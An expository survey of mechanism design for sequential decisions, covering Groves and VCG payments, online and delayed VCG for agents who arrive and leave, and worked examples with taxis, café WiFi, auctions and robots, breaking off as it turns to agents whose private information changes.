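# Mechanism design for sequential decisions: coordinating self-interested agents, and how it compares with reward design for cooperative learners

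## Self-interested agents, private information and payments: the background

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for agents who pursue their own interests and know things the designer does not. The agents may be people, firms or computer programs. The designer chooses the rules, including who pays whom, so that self-interested choices produce a good result for the whole system. The classical theory deals with one-off decisions, such as who gets a painting or whether a town builds a bridge. Later work extends it to sequences of decisions under uncertainty, where each choice changes what is possible next. In a related machine learning problem, an engineer trains several programs to cooperate. The engineer can set each program's objective directly, but must choose objectives that together produce good joint behaviour. Some of the formulas in the two fields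 are nearly the same, although the problems differ.

*Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State* (Cavallo, Parkes and Singh, 2012) gives the example of a taxi dispatcher who wants to assign cabs to clients so that total profit is as high as possible. The size of each fare is public because the client names the route when booking, but only the driver knows where their cab is, so the dispatcher has to ask. Each driver wants fares, and a driver who is far away can win more of them by claiming to be close.

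Suppose one client offers a fare of 20. Reaching the client would cost the nearer driver 3 and the farther driver 8, so the job is worth 17 to her and 12 to him. If the dispatcher sends whichever cab claims to be closest and charges nothing, both drivers have a reason to lie. If the dispatcher charges the chosen driver the full profit implied by the claimed position, the nearer driver would pay all 17 if she were honest, so she will claim to be farther away than she is while trying to appear closer than her rival. Charging the chosen driver the profit implied by the *other* driver's claim removes the incentive to lie. The nearer driver then pays 12 and keeps 5. No other claim would earn her more, because her claim affects whether she gets the job but not the price. The farther driver could still win the job by lying, but he would pay 17 for something worth 12 to him. This is the second-price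 auction that the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Nisan's textbook chapter *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* (2007) describes the whole field as a generalisation of it.

The dispatcher controls which cab goes where and how much money is paid, but not where a driver already is, what the fuel costs or how much the driver wants the work. The dispatcher also has to keep to the announced rule. Parkes (2004), in *On Learnable Mechanism Design*, points out that if an auctioneer cannot commit to selling at the second price, the auction starts to look like one in which winners pay their own bids, and bidders lose their reason to be honest.

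### The planning problem if nobody lied

A taxi dispatcher's earlier decisions affect later ones, because a cab sent across town may still be there when the next client calls. Parkes and Singh, in *An MDP-Based Approach to Online Mechanism Design*, observe that without private information such a problem would be an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice under uncertainty. An MDP has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward $r(s,a)$. Later rewards count for less, with a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now weighted by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

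A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to every state. Its value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total discounted reward that one can expect from starting in $s$ and following $\pi$. An optimal policy $\pi^*$ has the highest value in every state, and its value function $V^*$ satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

The action that attains the maximum is optimal in $s$. If the problem has a last period, the planner can solve it by working backwards from that period. If it has none, the planner can put any guess for $V^*$ into the right-hand side, take the result as the next guess, and repeat. The guesses converge to $V^*$ because $\gamma$ is below 1.

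*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. A walker moves along a corridor of three cells. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the walker in place. Entering the right-hand cell earns 1 and ends the walk, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. From the middle cell, walking right gives $V^*(M)=0.8+0.2\times0.9\times V^*(M)$, so $V^*(M)=0.8/0.82$, or about 0.976. The same reasoning gives about 0.857 for the left-hand cell. Starting one cell farther from the reward therefore lowers the expected discounted reward by about 0.119, and a dispatcher needs this kind of number for every cab.

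With several agents, the state describes every agent's situation, the action specifies what each agent does, and the reward is the sum of the agents' individual rewards, $r=\sum_i r_i$. The designer wants to maximise the system value, which is the value of the joint policy, and $V^*$ is the highest value any policy can reach. The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten cabs with a hundred possible positions each have $10^{20}$ joint states, so exact solutions are often infeasible to compute. Even a dispatcher who has computed $\pi^*$ exactly needs to know the current state before acting, and relies on the drivers to report it. If a driver reports a false position, the dispatcher chooses the action for the wrong state.

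### Types, reports and mechanisms

An agent's private information is its *type*, written $\theta_i$ for agent $i$. In the taxi example the type is a position. In Parkes and Singh's model, where agents come and go, it consists of an arrival time, a departure time and a value for every possible sequence of decisions. The agent's *report*, $\hat\theta_i$, is the type it claims to the designer, which may differ from $\theta_i$.

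A *mechanism* consists of a decision rule $f$, which turns the full list of reports $\hat\theta$ into a decision, and a payment rule $p_i(\hat\theta)$, which fixes what each agent pays. A negative payment is money that the agent receives. (Cavallo and colleagues count in the opposite direction, as transfers to the agents, so their formulas carry the opposite sign.) If $v_i$ is the value that agent $i$ places on a decision, its payoff, or utility, is value minus payment:

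$$u_i=v_i\big(f(\hat\theta),\theta_i\big)-p_i(\hat\theta)$$

The true type appears only inside $v_i$, and everything else depends on the reports. A false report can therefore change the decision and the payment, but not how much the agent values a given decision. The formula also assumes that agents measure every outcome in money and that a unit of money is worth the same to them whatever the decision. Nisan calls this assumption fairly reasonable in many circumstances.

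Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, without payments, when three or more outcomes are possible and agents may rank them in any order, the only decision rule that nobody can manipulate is one that lets a single agent dictate the choice. Payments can avoid this problem because the designer can charge a different price for each outcome, which makes an agent weigh how much it wants each one, whereas a ranking shows only the order.

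### Three strengths of truthfulness

A mechanism is *incentive compatible* when truthful reporting is each agent's best choice. Economists use three versions of this definition, which differ in what an agent may assume about the others.

In a *dominant-strategy* equilibrium, reporting truthfully is best for an agent whatever the others' types (their private information) and whatever they report, so it needs no beliefs about them. In an *ex post Nash* equilibrium, truthful reporting is best whatever the others' types, provided that they report honestly, so an agent must believe they are honest but needs to know nothing about their types. In a *Bayes-Nash* equilibrium, truthful reporting is best only on average over the others' types, so an agent must believe they are honest and have the correct probability distribution over their types. Parkes (2007), in *Online Mechanisms*, adds that this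 distribution must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

When agents report independent private values only once, dominant-strategy and ex post incentive compatibility are equivalent. Nisan shows that removing the actions that no type would ever take turns an ex post equilibrium into a dominant-strategy one. A truthful mechanism has no such actions, because every possible report is some type's honest report. The two conditions differ when agents report repeatedly, because a sequence of lies need not match any honest agent's history.

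Bayes-Nash equilibrium relies on much stronger assumptions, as the ordinary sealed-bid auction shows, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Nisan considers two bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and supposes that one of them always bids half of their value. The other, with value $a$, wins with probability $2x$ by bidding $x$ (for $x$ up to one half) and then gains $a-x$. The expected gain, $2x(a-x)$, is largest at $x=a/2$. Bidding half of one's value is therefore the best reply to a bidder who does the same, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium. This result depends entirely on the assumed distribution. A bidder who expects stronger competition should bid closer to their value, and one with the wrong expectations will bid too much or too little.

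### The revelation principle

A mechanism need not ask agents for their types. It may run over many rounds, and agents may respond with elaborate strategies. The *revelation principle* lets the designer set most of this variety aside. If some mechanism produces an outcome in equilibrium, then a mechanism that only asks agents for their types produces the same outcome and payments in an equilibrium where everyone reports truthfully.

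The proof constructs a new mechanism from the original one and the agents' equilibrium strategies. The agents report their types, and the designer plays those strategies for them. If an agent could gain by lying under the new rules, it could also have gained by departing from its strategy under the old ones, which is impossible in an equilibrium. In the sealed-bid auction, each bidder's equilibrium strategy is to bid half its value, so the auctioneer would instead ask each bidder for its value, sell to the one who reports the higher value and charge half of that report. Because the auctioneer already halves the reports, a bidder who also understated its value would in effect be bidding less than its equilibrium bid.

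According to the Nobel Prize (2018) account of the 2007 economics award, Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973, and several economists, including Roger Myerson, extended it independently at the end of that decade. The principle makes the search for the best mechanism much smaller, because a designer needs to consider only truthful ones. It also means that proving no truthful mechanism achieves a goal is enough to prove that no mechanism does.

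The revelation principle describes what is achievable but doesn't account for the effort required. Reporting complete types can take a lot of work when a multi-round procedure would take little. In an auction with rising prices, as Parkes notes, a bidder can often get by with rough upper and lower bounds on the item's value. The principle can also fail when agents come and go and cannot send messages while absent, though Parkes's *Online Mechanisms* describes a fix that requires agents to also send a signal in every period for which they claim to be present.

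### Participation and the budget

A truthful mechanism is of little use if agents refuse to join it or the designer cannot afford to run it. A mechanism is *individually rational* when no agent loses by taking part. The strongest form, ex post, requires that no agent loses in any outcome. The interim form requires that no agent expects to lose once it knows its own type, and the ex ante form requires that no agent expects to lose before events unfold. The choice of form matters more in sequential problems than in one-off ones, because an agent that accepted a fair gamble at the start may want to leave partway through if the gamble has gone badly.

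*Budget balance* is strong when the agents' payments sum to zero, so that money only moves among the agents. It is weak when the sum is zero or more, so that the designer may collect a surplus but never has to put money in. Either form can hold in every outcome or only in expectation, and a dispatcher whose payments balance only in expectation can still run out of cash in a bad month.

### The Groves payment

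The central payment formula comes from Groves (1973). *Incentives in Teams* considers a firm whose head coordinates independent divisions using reports from their managers. Each division keeps its own profit, so a manager may gain by sending the head false information. Paying managers a wage only when they decide correctly would prevent this, but the head would already have to know the correct decisions. Groves instead lets each manager keep the division's own profit and adds the profit that the head expects all the other divisions to make, minus a fixed charge. Under this scheme, selfish managers behave as if they were a team.

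In the notation above, let $f$ choose the decision with the largest total reported value, and let $\hat\theta_{-i}$ stand for the reports of everyone except $i$. The *Groves payment* is

$$p_i(\hat\theta)=h_i(\hat\theta_{-i})-\sum_{j\neq i}v_j\big(f(\hat\theta),\hat\theta_j\big)$$

where $h_i$ may be any function of the others' reports. To see why it works, substitute it into the agent's utility:

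$$u_i=\Big[v_i\big(f(\hat\theta),\theta_i\big)+\sum_{j\neq i}v_j\big(f(\hat\theta),\hat\theta_j\big)\Big]-h_i(\hat\theta_{-i})$$

Agent $i$ cannot influence the last term. The bracket is the system value of the chosen decision, calculated from $i$'s true type and the others' reported types. If $i$ reports truthfully, $f$ selects the decision that maximizes this value, so no other report can make $i$ better off. This holds whatever the others report, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy.

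The agent's payoff is now the system value minus a term it cannot influence. The payments ensure that the best decision for the system also gives the agent its highest payoff, without changing the agent's own preferences. The proof relies on $f$ finding the true maximum. If $f$ returns a decision that is good but not optimal, an agent may find a lie that leads $f$ to a better one, and the guarantee no longer holds. Cavallo and colleagues extend the construction to the taxi dispatcher by replacing $f$ with the optimal policy and paying in every period.

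Nisan proves that, under a mild condition, every payment rule that makes truth-telling a dominant strategy while maximising the system value has the Groves form. The condition is that the set of valuations an agent might have is connected, with no gaps in it. A designer who wants better properties can therefore change only $h_i$.

### From Groves to VCG

Setting $h_i$ to zero is the simplest choice and a ruinous one. Each agent then receives everybody else's value in cash, so with $n$ agents the designer pays out $n-1$ times the system value. The remedy is to charge each agent the best total that the others could have reached without it. This gives the *VCG payment*, in which $b$ ranges over all possible decisions:

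$$p_i(\hat\theta)=\max_b\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(b,\hat\theta_j)-\sum_{j\neq i}v_j\big(f(\hat\theta),\hat\theta_j\big)$$

The maximum is what the others could have had without $i$, and the sum after the minus sign is what they actually get. The agent pays the difference, which is the loss its presence causes them. VCG stands for Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Groves. In *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves Mechanisms*, Milgrom (2012) credits their papers of 1961, 1971 and 1973 with the idea. Nisan uses the name VCG more broadly, for the whole Groves family, and calls this choice of $h_i$ the Clarke pivot rule.

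Under truthful reports, an agent's payoff now equals its *marginal contribution*, which is the system value with the agent present minus the best system value without it. The difference reward used to train cooperative learners is similar, but it replaces the agent's action with a fixed default instead of removing the agent. If no agent ever places a negative value on a decision, VCG has two useful properties. Payments are never negative, because the others cannot do better under the chosen decision than under the one that is best for them alone, so the budget is weakly balanced. No agent loses by joining, because the decision that was best for the others is still available when the agent is present and gives it at least zero. Parkes adds that among all truthful, value-maximising and individually rational mechanisms, VCG leaves the designer with the most money in expectation.

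Where some agents bear costs, the payments the designer collects may not cover the payments it makes. Suppose a seller values an object at 4 and a buyer values it at 7, so they should trade. If no money is to change hands when trade falls through, the Groves form requires that the buyer pay 4 and the seller receive 7, with the designer supplying the missing 3. No other payment rule that meets this condition is both truthful and value-maximising, so the designer can remove the subsidy only by giving up one of these three requirements.

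### Two items and three bidders

Garrido-Merchán illustrates VCG payments with an auction of two items, A and B. Bidder 1 wants only A and values it at 6. Bidder 2 wants only B and values it at 5. Bidder 3 values the pair at 9 but has no use for either item alone. Giving A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2 yields a total value of 11, which is more than the 9 from selling the pair to bidder 3.

| Bidder | Best total for the others without this bidder | Others' total in the chosen allocation | Payment | Payoff |
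|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Without bidder 1, the best allocation gives both items to bidder 3, who values the pair at 9. With bidder 1 present, the other bidders get a total value of only 5, all of it from bidder 2's item, so bidder 1 pays the difference of 4. By the same reasoning, bidder 2 pays 3. Bidder 3's presence doesn't affect what the others get, so bidder 3 pays nothing, and the designer collects 7 in total. If the designer had set $h_i$ to zero, the bidders would instead have received 5, 6 and 11, and the designer would have paid out 22 for an allocation worth 11.

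Now suppose bidder 3 lies and reports 12 for the pair. This exceeds 11, so bidder 3 gets both items. The other two get nothing, when they could have had 11 between them, so bidder 3 pays 11. The pair is worth only 9 to bidder 3, whose payoff is therefore −2, compared with 0 for an honest report.

Bidder 1 does no better by understating its value. If it reports 5 instead of 6, it still wins A, because 5 plus bidder 2's 5 exceeds bidder 3's 9, and it still pays 4. If it reports 3, the total falls to 8, so bidder 3 wins the pair and bidder 1's payoff drops from 2 to 0. Bidder 1's threshold for winning is a report of 4, which equals its payment and depends only on the reports of bidders 2 and 3.

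## Mechanisms for agents who arrive and leave over time

The basic VCG mechanism needs all the agents to be present at the start, but a taxi dispatcher's clients call throughout the day. *Online mechanism design* is the study of such cases, where agents come and go. It is "online" in the computer-science sense that the designer must make decisions as information comes in, without knowing who will arrive next. An agent can lie about when it arrived as well as about what it values.

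*Pricing WiFi at Starbucks* (Friedman and Parkes, 2003) posed the problem in this form. Parkes and Singh then showed how to write it as an MDP and derive payments from the solution. Such markets are now common. *Dynamic Market Design* (Che, 2026) lists cloud computing, gig platforms such as TaskRabbit, and blockchains, where both transactions and the blocks that hold them arrive at random. Ride-hailing platforms mostly assign drivers by proximity and order of arrival, although Che mentions Liftago, a Czech platform that uses auctions.

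### Lying about time

Running a second-price auction in every period, the obvious approach, can reward buyers for delaying their bids. Parkes gives the example of Jane, who can make one ice cream cone an hour and has to sell it before it melts. Two buyers, who value a cone at 100 and 80, arrive in the first hour and are willing to wait until the second. A third buyer, with a value of 60, arrives in the second hour. If everyone is honest, the first buyer gets the first cone for 80 and the second buyer gets the next one for 60. But if the first buyer waits an hour to bid, the second buyer, now bidding alone, gets the first cone for nothing, and the first buyer gets the next one for 60. Although a winner's bid doesn't affect the price within a single second-price auction, a buyer facing a sequence of them can choose which one to enter and therefore whom to compete against.

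In this simple case, the seller can fix the problem by charging each winner the lowest bid that would still have won an item at some point during the winner's stay. Both of Jane's patient buyers would then pay 60, and neither would gain by waiting. The seller must also keep each item until the winner's reported departure, so that nobody benefits from claiming to stay longer than they will. Holding items back is easier with hockey tickets, the example *Dynamic Incentive Mechanisms* (Parkes, Cavallo and colleagues, 2010) uses to explain the rule. The rule relies on each buyer wanting one item and caring only about getting it in time. Agents with more complicated preferences over sequences of decisions need a different payment rule.

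Agents may have reason to lie about when they arrive even when no money is involved. *Online Housing Market* (2025) studies agents who each bring an item to swap. In one example, agent 1 wants agent 4's item, while agents 2 and 4 both want agent 1's. If agent 1 reports her arrival honestly, the rule under study groups her with agent 2, and she ends up with either her own item or agent 2's. If she claims to arrive after agent 2 has left, the rule groups her with agent 4, and she gets the item she wanted.

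An agent can usually pretend to arrive late but not early, because it cannot report before it knows its own type or has heard of the mechanism. Friedman and Parkes realised that this makes the designer's task easier. They call a decision rule *time monotonic* if no agent can raise the total value by reporting a later arrival, whatever value it reports. They prove that, with VCG payments, reporting honestly and immediately is a dominant strategy exactly when the decision rule is time monotonic.

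### WiFi in a café

Friedman and Parkes take their title from the example of a café with a limited number of wireless channels. Customers arrive, stay for a coffee and differ in how much they want to be online. A customer who finds the price high may delay requesting a connection, hoping the price will fall.

The problem is easier if the café can interrupt customers. Suppose that it can disconnect and reconnect them without any loss, and that each customer has a constant value per minute. With $m$ channels, the café should always serve the $m$ customers with the highest values, and knowing the future would not help. VCG then amounts to a series of auctions in which each winner pays the highest losing bid, and honest reporting is a dominant strategy. If the café has to serve each customer until they leave, it may give its last channel to someone who barely wants it just before a customer with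 an urgent deadline walks in. No rule can prevent every such mistake, so the café has to weigh the probabilities of later arrivals.

Friedman and Parkes (2002), in a longer version of *Pricing WiFi at Starbucks*, calculate how much value a very simple rule would lose. Their café has one channel, customers arrive and leave at random, and a customer's value per unit of time is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Under this rule, the café sets a fixed price and serves customers in order of arrival. Anyone who values the connection above the price has an incentive to ask for it immediately. When an average of one customer arrives during a typical customer's stay, the best price is 0.21 and produces a value of 0.330 per unit of time. A café that could interrupt people freely and always serve the customer with the highest value would produce 0.368, which no mechanism without interruptions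 can exceed. At the four levels of traffic they tried, the fixed price fell 3% to 10% short of this upper limit.

In this café, then, a more complex mechanism could add only a little, and Friedman and Parkes suggest that simplicity may justify the loss. Even a modest refinement brings back the problem of timing. If the price depends on how many customers are present, a newcomer may wait for someone else to arrive or leave. More elaborate mechanisms help more when agents want different combinations of things at different times, because a single price cannot reflect those differences.

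### Reports and past decisions as the state

Parkes and Singh write agent $i$'s type as $\theta_i=(a_i,d_i,v_i)$, where $a_i$ is its arrival time, $d_i$ its departure time and $v_i$ its values for decisions. The agent gets no value from decisions made before it arrives or after it departs. Each type is drawn independently from a probability distribution that the designer and all the agents know. An agent's type does not change after it arrives. The next section covers agents whose information keeps changing.

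The state in period $t$ is the history of everything that agents have reported and the designer has decided:

$$h_t=(\hat\theta^{1},\dots,\hat\theta^{t};\;k_1,\dots,k_{t-1})$$

Here $\hat\theta^{t}$ is the list of types that agents report in period $t$, and $k_t$ is the decision in that period. After each decision, chance determines who arrives next, which gives the transition probabilities of the MDP. Agent $i$'s reward is the amount by which the latest decision raises its value:

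$$r_i(h_t,k_t)=v_i(k_1,\dots,k_t)-v_i(k_1,\dots,k_{t-1})$$

These rewards add up to the agent's value for the whole sequence. For example, a café customer might value any ten-minute connection in the next half hour at 50 cents. The whole 50 cents then counts as a reward in the period when the café commits to a particular ten-minute slot.

The designer can then solve this MDP for the optimal policy $\pi^*$ and its value $V^*$. The full history is an unwieldy state, but a shorter summary is often enough. Jane, for instance, needs to know only which buyers are present and which of them already have a cone. In the café without interruptions, even the summary has to describe every customer, so exact solutions quickly become impractical. *Approximately Efficient Online Mechanism Design* therefore uses sampling to find approximate solutions, which a later section discusses. The work that Che surveys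 avoids long histories by choosing the long-run distribution of queue lengths instead of a decision for every history.

To illustrate the payments, suppose a seller has one item and must sell it by period 2. Agent 1 arrives in period 1 and values the item at 6, whether he receives it in period 1 or period 2. Agent 2, who values it at 10, arrives in period 2 with probability 1/2.

Selling to agent 1 immediately produces a value of 6. Waiting produces 10 if agent 2 arrives and 6 otherwise, or 8 on average, so waiting is optimal. Without agent 1, the expected value would be 5. Agent 1's expected marginal contribution is therefore $8-5=3$.

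### Delayed VCG: settling up at the end

One way to adapt VCG is to make decisions as time goes by but collect the payments after the last period, when everyone's arrival is known. Let $R(\hat\theta)$ be the total reported value that the policy has produced by then, and let $R_i(\hat\theta)$ be agent $i$'s share of it. Let $R(\hat\theta_{-i})$ be the total that the optimal policy would have produced with the same arrivals but without agent $i$. The *delayed VCG* payment, which Parkes and Singh take from Friedman and Parkes, is

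$$p_i=R_i(\hat\theta)-\big[R(\hat\theta)-R(\hat\theta_{-i})\big]$$

The agent pays its reported value minus its marginal contribution, which is the same as the loss its presence caused the others.

In the example, agent 1 pays nothing. If agent 2 arrives and gets the item, the total value is 10 with or without agent 1, so agent 1 pays $0-(10-10)=0$. If agent 2 does not arrive, agent 1 gets the item and pays $6-(6-0)=0$. Agent 1's payoff is 6 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 3. If agent 2 arrives, it pays 6 because agent 1 would otherwise have gotten the item.

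To see why honesty pays in general, suppose that the other agents are honest. As with any Groves payment, agent $i$'s payoff is the system value minus a term that its report cannot affect:

$$u_i=v_i(k,\theta_i)+\sum_{j\neq i}R_j(\hat\theta)-R(\hat\theta_{-i})$$

where $k$ is the sequence of decisions that follows from the reports. Agent $i$ also cannot affect what the others received before it arrived. What remains is the true value of the whole system from its arrival onward, and the agent wants the expected value of this to be as high as possible. The designer chose $\pi^*$ to maximise the same quantity.

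If some lie raised the agent's expected payoff, it would have to lead to decisions with a higher expected system value than telling the truth would. But a designer who knew the truth could have made those same decisions, which contradicts the optimality of $\pi^*$. So no lie is profitable. If the lie is a late report, the designer can imitate it by ignoring the agent for a few periods, as long as the rules allow decisions about the agent to wait. Parkes and Singh call this option *stalling*, and their theorem assumes it. Because arrival time is part of the type, the theorem covers reporting immediately on arrival as well as reporting values honestly.

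Delayed VCG has practical drawbacks. Café customers may not learn what they owe until long after they have gone home. The designer also has to keep simulating what would have happened without each agent, which Friedman and Parkes call a "virtual world," until that agent's absence would no longer make a difference.

### Online VCG: using the expected contribution

Parkes and Singh's own mechanism, *online VCG*, replaces the agent's actual marginal contribution with the one the designer expects when the agent reports its arrival:

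$$p_i=R_i(\hat\theta)-\big[V^*(h_{\hat a_i})-V^*(h^{-i}_{\hat a_i})\big]$$

Here $\hat a_i$ is the reported arrival period, and $h^{-i}$ is the same state with agent $i$ removed. The designer can compute the bracketed term immediately and collect the payment as soon as later decisions can no longer change the agent's value. For each agent, the designer needs only one extra number, the value of the arrival state without that agent, and doesn't have to simulate a separate history.

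In the example the bracket is $8-5=3$. Agent 1 pays $6-3=3$ if it gets the item and $0-3=-3$ if it doesn't, so in the second case it receives 3. Its payoff is 3 either way, and so no longer depends on whether agent 2 arrives. Its expected payment is zero, as under delayed VCG. The seller's income is also steadier. If agent 2 arrives, the seller collects 6 from agent 2 and gives 3 to agent 1; otherwise it collects 3 from agent 1. It nets 3 in both cases, whereas under delayed VCG it would collect either 6 or nothing.

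The next table gives the result of several possible reports from agent 1 under online VCG, with agent 2 reporting honestly.

| Agent 1's report | Payment if agent 2 arrives | Payment if agent 2 does not arrive | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| A value of 4 | −2 | 2 | 3 |
| A value of 12 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| The true value, but leaving after period 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| The true value, but arriving in period 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

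Reporting a value of 4 doesn't change who gets the item, so agent 1 neither gains nor loses. Reporting 12, or claiming to be in a hurry, guarantees agent 1 the item but costs 5, the expected value of keeping it for agent 2.

The late report in the last row needs a closer look, because the agent's reported arrival determines when the designer calculates the bracket. Could an agent pick a moment when its contribution happens to look large? It cannot do so on average, and Parkes gives a clear version of the proof. Suppose that agent $i$ arrives in period $a_i$ but reports $c$ periods later, while everyone else is honest. Its expected payoff is $A+B-C$, where

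- $A$ is its own true value from the decisions that follow;
- $B$ is the others' expected value from period $a_i+c$ onward, given its report;
- $C$ is the others' expected value from period $a_i+c$ onward if agent $i$ were absent.

Let $D$ be the expected value that the others receive during the $c$ periods of silence. Adding $D$ to both $B$ and $C$ leaves the payoff unchanged:

$$A+B-C=A+(B+D)-(C+D)$$

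During the silence the designer does not know that agent $i$ is there, so it makes the same decisions as it would if the agent were absent. $C+D$ is therefore the others' expected value from period $a_i$ onward without agent $i$, and no report from agent $i$ can change it. $A+(B+D)$ is the true expected value of the whole system from the agent's real arrival. The optimal policy maximizes this value when it has the correct information from the start, so the agent does best to report honestly and at once.

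A late report removes the same amount from both values in the bracket. Suppose a third agent gets a benefit of 4 in period 1, whatever happens to the item. If agent 1 reports on time, the values with and without agent 1 are 12 and 9. If agent 1 waits until period 2, neither value includes the 4, and they average 8 and 5, so the difference is still 3.

A designer can sometimes get these results without asking agents to report their complete types. In *Auctions with Dynamic Populations*, Said (2010) studies a market where buyers and objects arrive at random, and shows that a sequence of rising-price auctions gives the same outcomes as an efficient dynamic VCG mechanism.

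### Why the designer must be able to wait

In a variant of the example, the seller must decide about each buyer as soon as the buyer reports. When agent 1 reports in period 1, the seller hands over the item, because this yields a value of 6, while turning agent 1 away and waiting for agent 2 yields an expected value of 5. Under online VCG, agent 1 pays $6-(6-5)=5$ and has a net gain of 1. Under delayed VCG, it pays 10 if agent 2 arrives and 0 otherwise, which also averages 5.

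If agent 1 hides until period 2, the seller sees nobody in period 1 and keeps the item. In period 2 the seller gives it to agent 2 if agent 2 is there, and otherwise to agent 1, who pays nothing. Hiding raises agent 1's expected payoff from 1 to 3, so it will hide. This also raises the expected system value from 6 to 8, because agent 1 delays the allocation, which the rules forbid the seller to do. The payments still align agent 1's interests with the system value, so agent 1 gains by lying about when it arrived.

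Parkes and Singh state the general result that delayed VCG cannot be Bayes-Nash incentive compatible if agents have any patience and waiting would improve the policy. The same holds for online VCG, which has the same expected payments. Friedman and Parkes point out for the café that choosing the best policy among those that never wait does not solve the problem, because that policy may still be worse than one that waits, and patient customers can exploit the difference. If the designer can delay any decision that affects an agent's value, an optimal policy already includes all useful waiting, and agents gain nothing by adding more.

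This can be an awkward requirement, since customers often want an early answer. A related difficulty arises with computing jobs in *Truthful Online Scheduling with Commitments* (2015), which gives a method for turning a truthful scheduler into one that makes commitments. Under this method, users still have no reason to lie about a job's value, deadline or size, but they may gain by misreporting when it arrived, so the resulting mechanism is truthful only if arrival times are public.

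### What the agents must believe

Truthful reporting is only a Bayes-Nash equilibrium in these mechanisms, because the designer's policy and payments depend on a forecast. Parkes and colleagues illustrate this with two hockey tickets, one for sale on Monday and one on Tuesday. Two patient fans value a ticket at $900 and $1,000. A third fan will arrive on Tuesday with a value equally likely to be anywhere from $300 to $600. Each patient fan who reports on Monday pays $450, the average loss to the third fan. But if the third fan always bids $300, regardless of the ticket's true value to them, the $1,000 fan can wait until Tuesday and pay less. The cancellation in the proof holds on average under the designer's forecast, and here the forecast is wrong about what the third fan will report.

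A Bayes-Nash equilibrium requires a correct, shared forecast. Such a forecast is plausible when a search engine sells advertisements, because it has a lot of data about its buyers, but much less plausible in a one-off sale.

A designer without reliable probabilities can look for a mechanism that does reasonably well in the worst case. Parkes describes one for selling a single item to a known number of buyers who arrive in random order. The seller waits until about 37% ($1/e$) of the bids are in and notes the two highest. If the highest bidder is still present, they get the item at the second-highest price. Otherwise, the next buyer to bid at least as much as the highest early bid gets the item and pays the amount of that early bid. Honest reporting is a dominant strategy as long as nobody can report before arriving. With many buyers, however, the mechanism guarantees only about 37% of the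 highest value in expectation.

More recent work, such as *Online Mechanism Design with Predictions* (2023), gives the seller predictions to use in auctions where bidders can misreport their value, arrival and departure. Worst-case methods are hard to combine with VCG payments. Friedman and Parkes explain that agents care about their expected payoff, so they may still profit from lying under a decision rule with the best possible worst-case guarantee.

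### Who joins, and whether the designer runs a deficit

Parkes and Singh give one condition that secures individual rationality and another that secures budget balance.

*Value-monotonicity* means that a new arrival never lowers the expected value of the system:

$$V^*(h_t)-V^*(h_t^{-i})\geq 0$$

for every state $h_t$ in which agent $i$ has just arrived. The left-hand side is an honest agent's expected payoff, so the condition ensures that no agent expects to lose by joining. Under online VCG the guarantee is stronger. Once the agent has arrived, its payoff equals the left-hand side whatever happens next, so it cannot lose even after the fact.

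The difference matters to an agent who can't wait. Suppose agent 1 still values the item at 6 but needs it in period 1. The seller hands it over immediately. Under delayed VCG, agent 1 then pays 10 if agent 2 arrives and nothing otherwise, so its payoff is either −4 or 6. Under online VCG, it pays 5 and its payoff is 1 either way. Both mechanisms give it an average payoff of 1, but under delayed VCG it may well end up worse off than if it hadn't joined.

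The café satisfies value-monotonicity because it can ignore a customer who would add nothing. A designer cannot always ignore a new arrival, and Parkes and Singh give the example of a robot that blocks other robots. Suppose a robot in a narrow corridor expects to make deliveries worth 10. A second robot arrives with a delivery worth 2 and gets in the way, so the first can now make deliveries worth only 5. The total value falls from 10 to 7. The newcomer would have to pay 5, the loss it causes, for a delivery worth 2, so its owner would rather keep it out of the mechanism.

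*No-positive-externalities* means that a new arrival never makes the other agents better off in expectation. If $\mathbb{E}[v_i]$ is the value that agent $i$ can expect from the optimal policy, the condition is

$$V^*(h_t)-\mathbb{E}[v_i]\leq V^*(h_t^{-i})$$

The agent's expected payment is the right-hand side minus the left-hand side. The condition keeps this expected payment at zero or more for every agent, so the budget is weakly balanced in expectation.

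The café satisfies this condition too, since a new customer can only take up channels that others might want. The condition can fail when agents supply resources as well as use them, or when a task needs several agents. Suppose two robots arrive together and can move a crate only as a pair. Moving it is worth 5 to each owner, so the system value is 10 with both robots and 0 if either is missing. Each robot's marginal contribution is therefore 10, and each owner pays $5-10=-5$. The designer has to pay the two owners 10 in total, the full value of the job.

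## Mechanisms for agents who stay and whose private information changes

In online VCG, each agent reports once, on arrival, because by then it already knows everything about its own values. A taxi driver, by contrast, works for a dispatcher all day, and her position keeps changing.

Suppose a seller will allocate one item in period 2, with no discounting. Agent 2 values the item at 6. Agent 1 arrives in period 1 knowing only that its value will be 12, 9 or 3 with equal probability, and it learns which in period 2. If agent 1 reports only on arrival, the seller can do no better than give agent 1 the item, because agent 1's average value of 8 exceeds agent 2's 6. The expected system value is then 8. If the seller asks again in period 2, it can give the item to agent 2 whenever agent 1's value is 3, which raises the expected system value to $(12+9+6)/3=9$.

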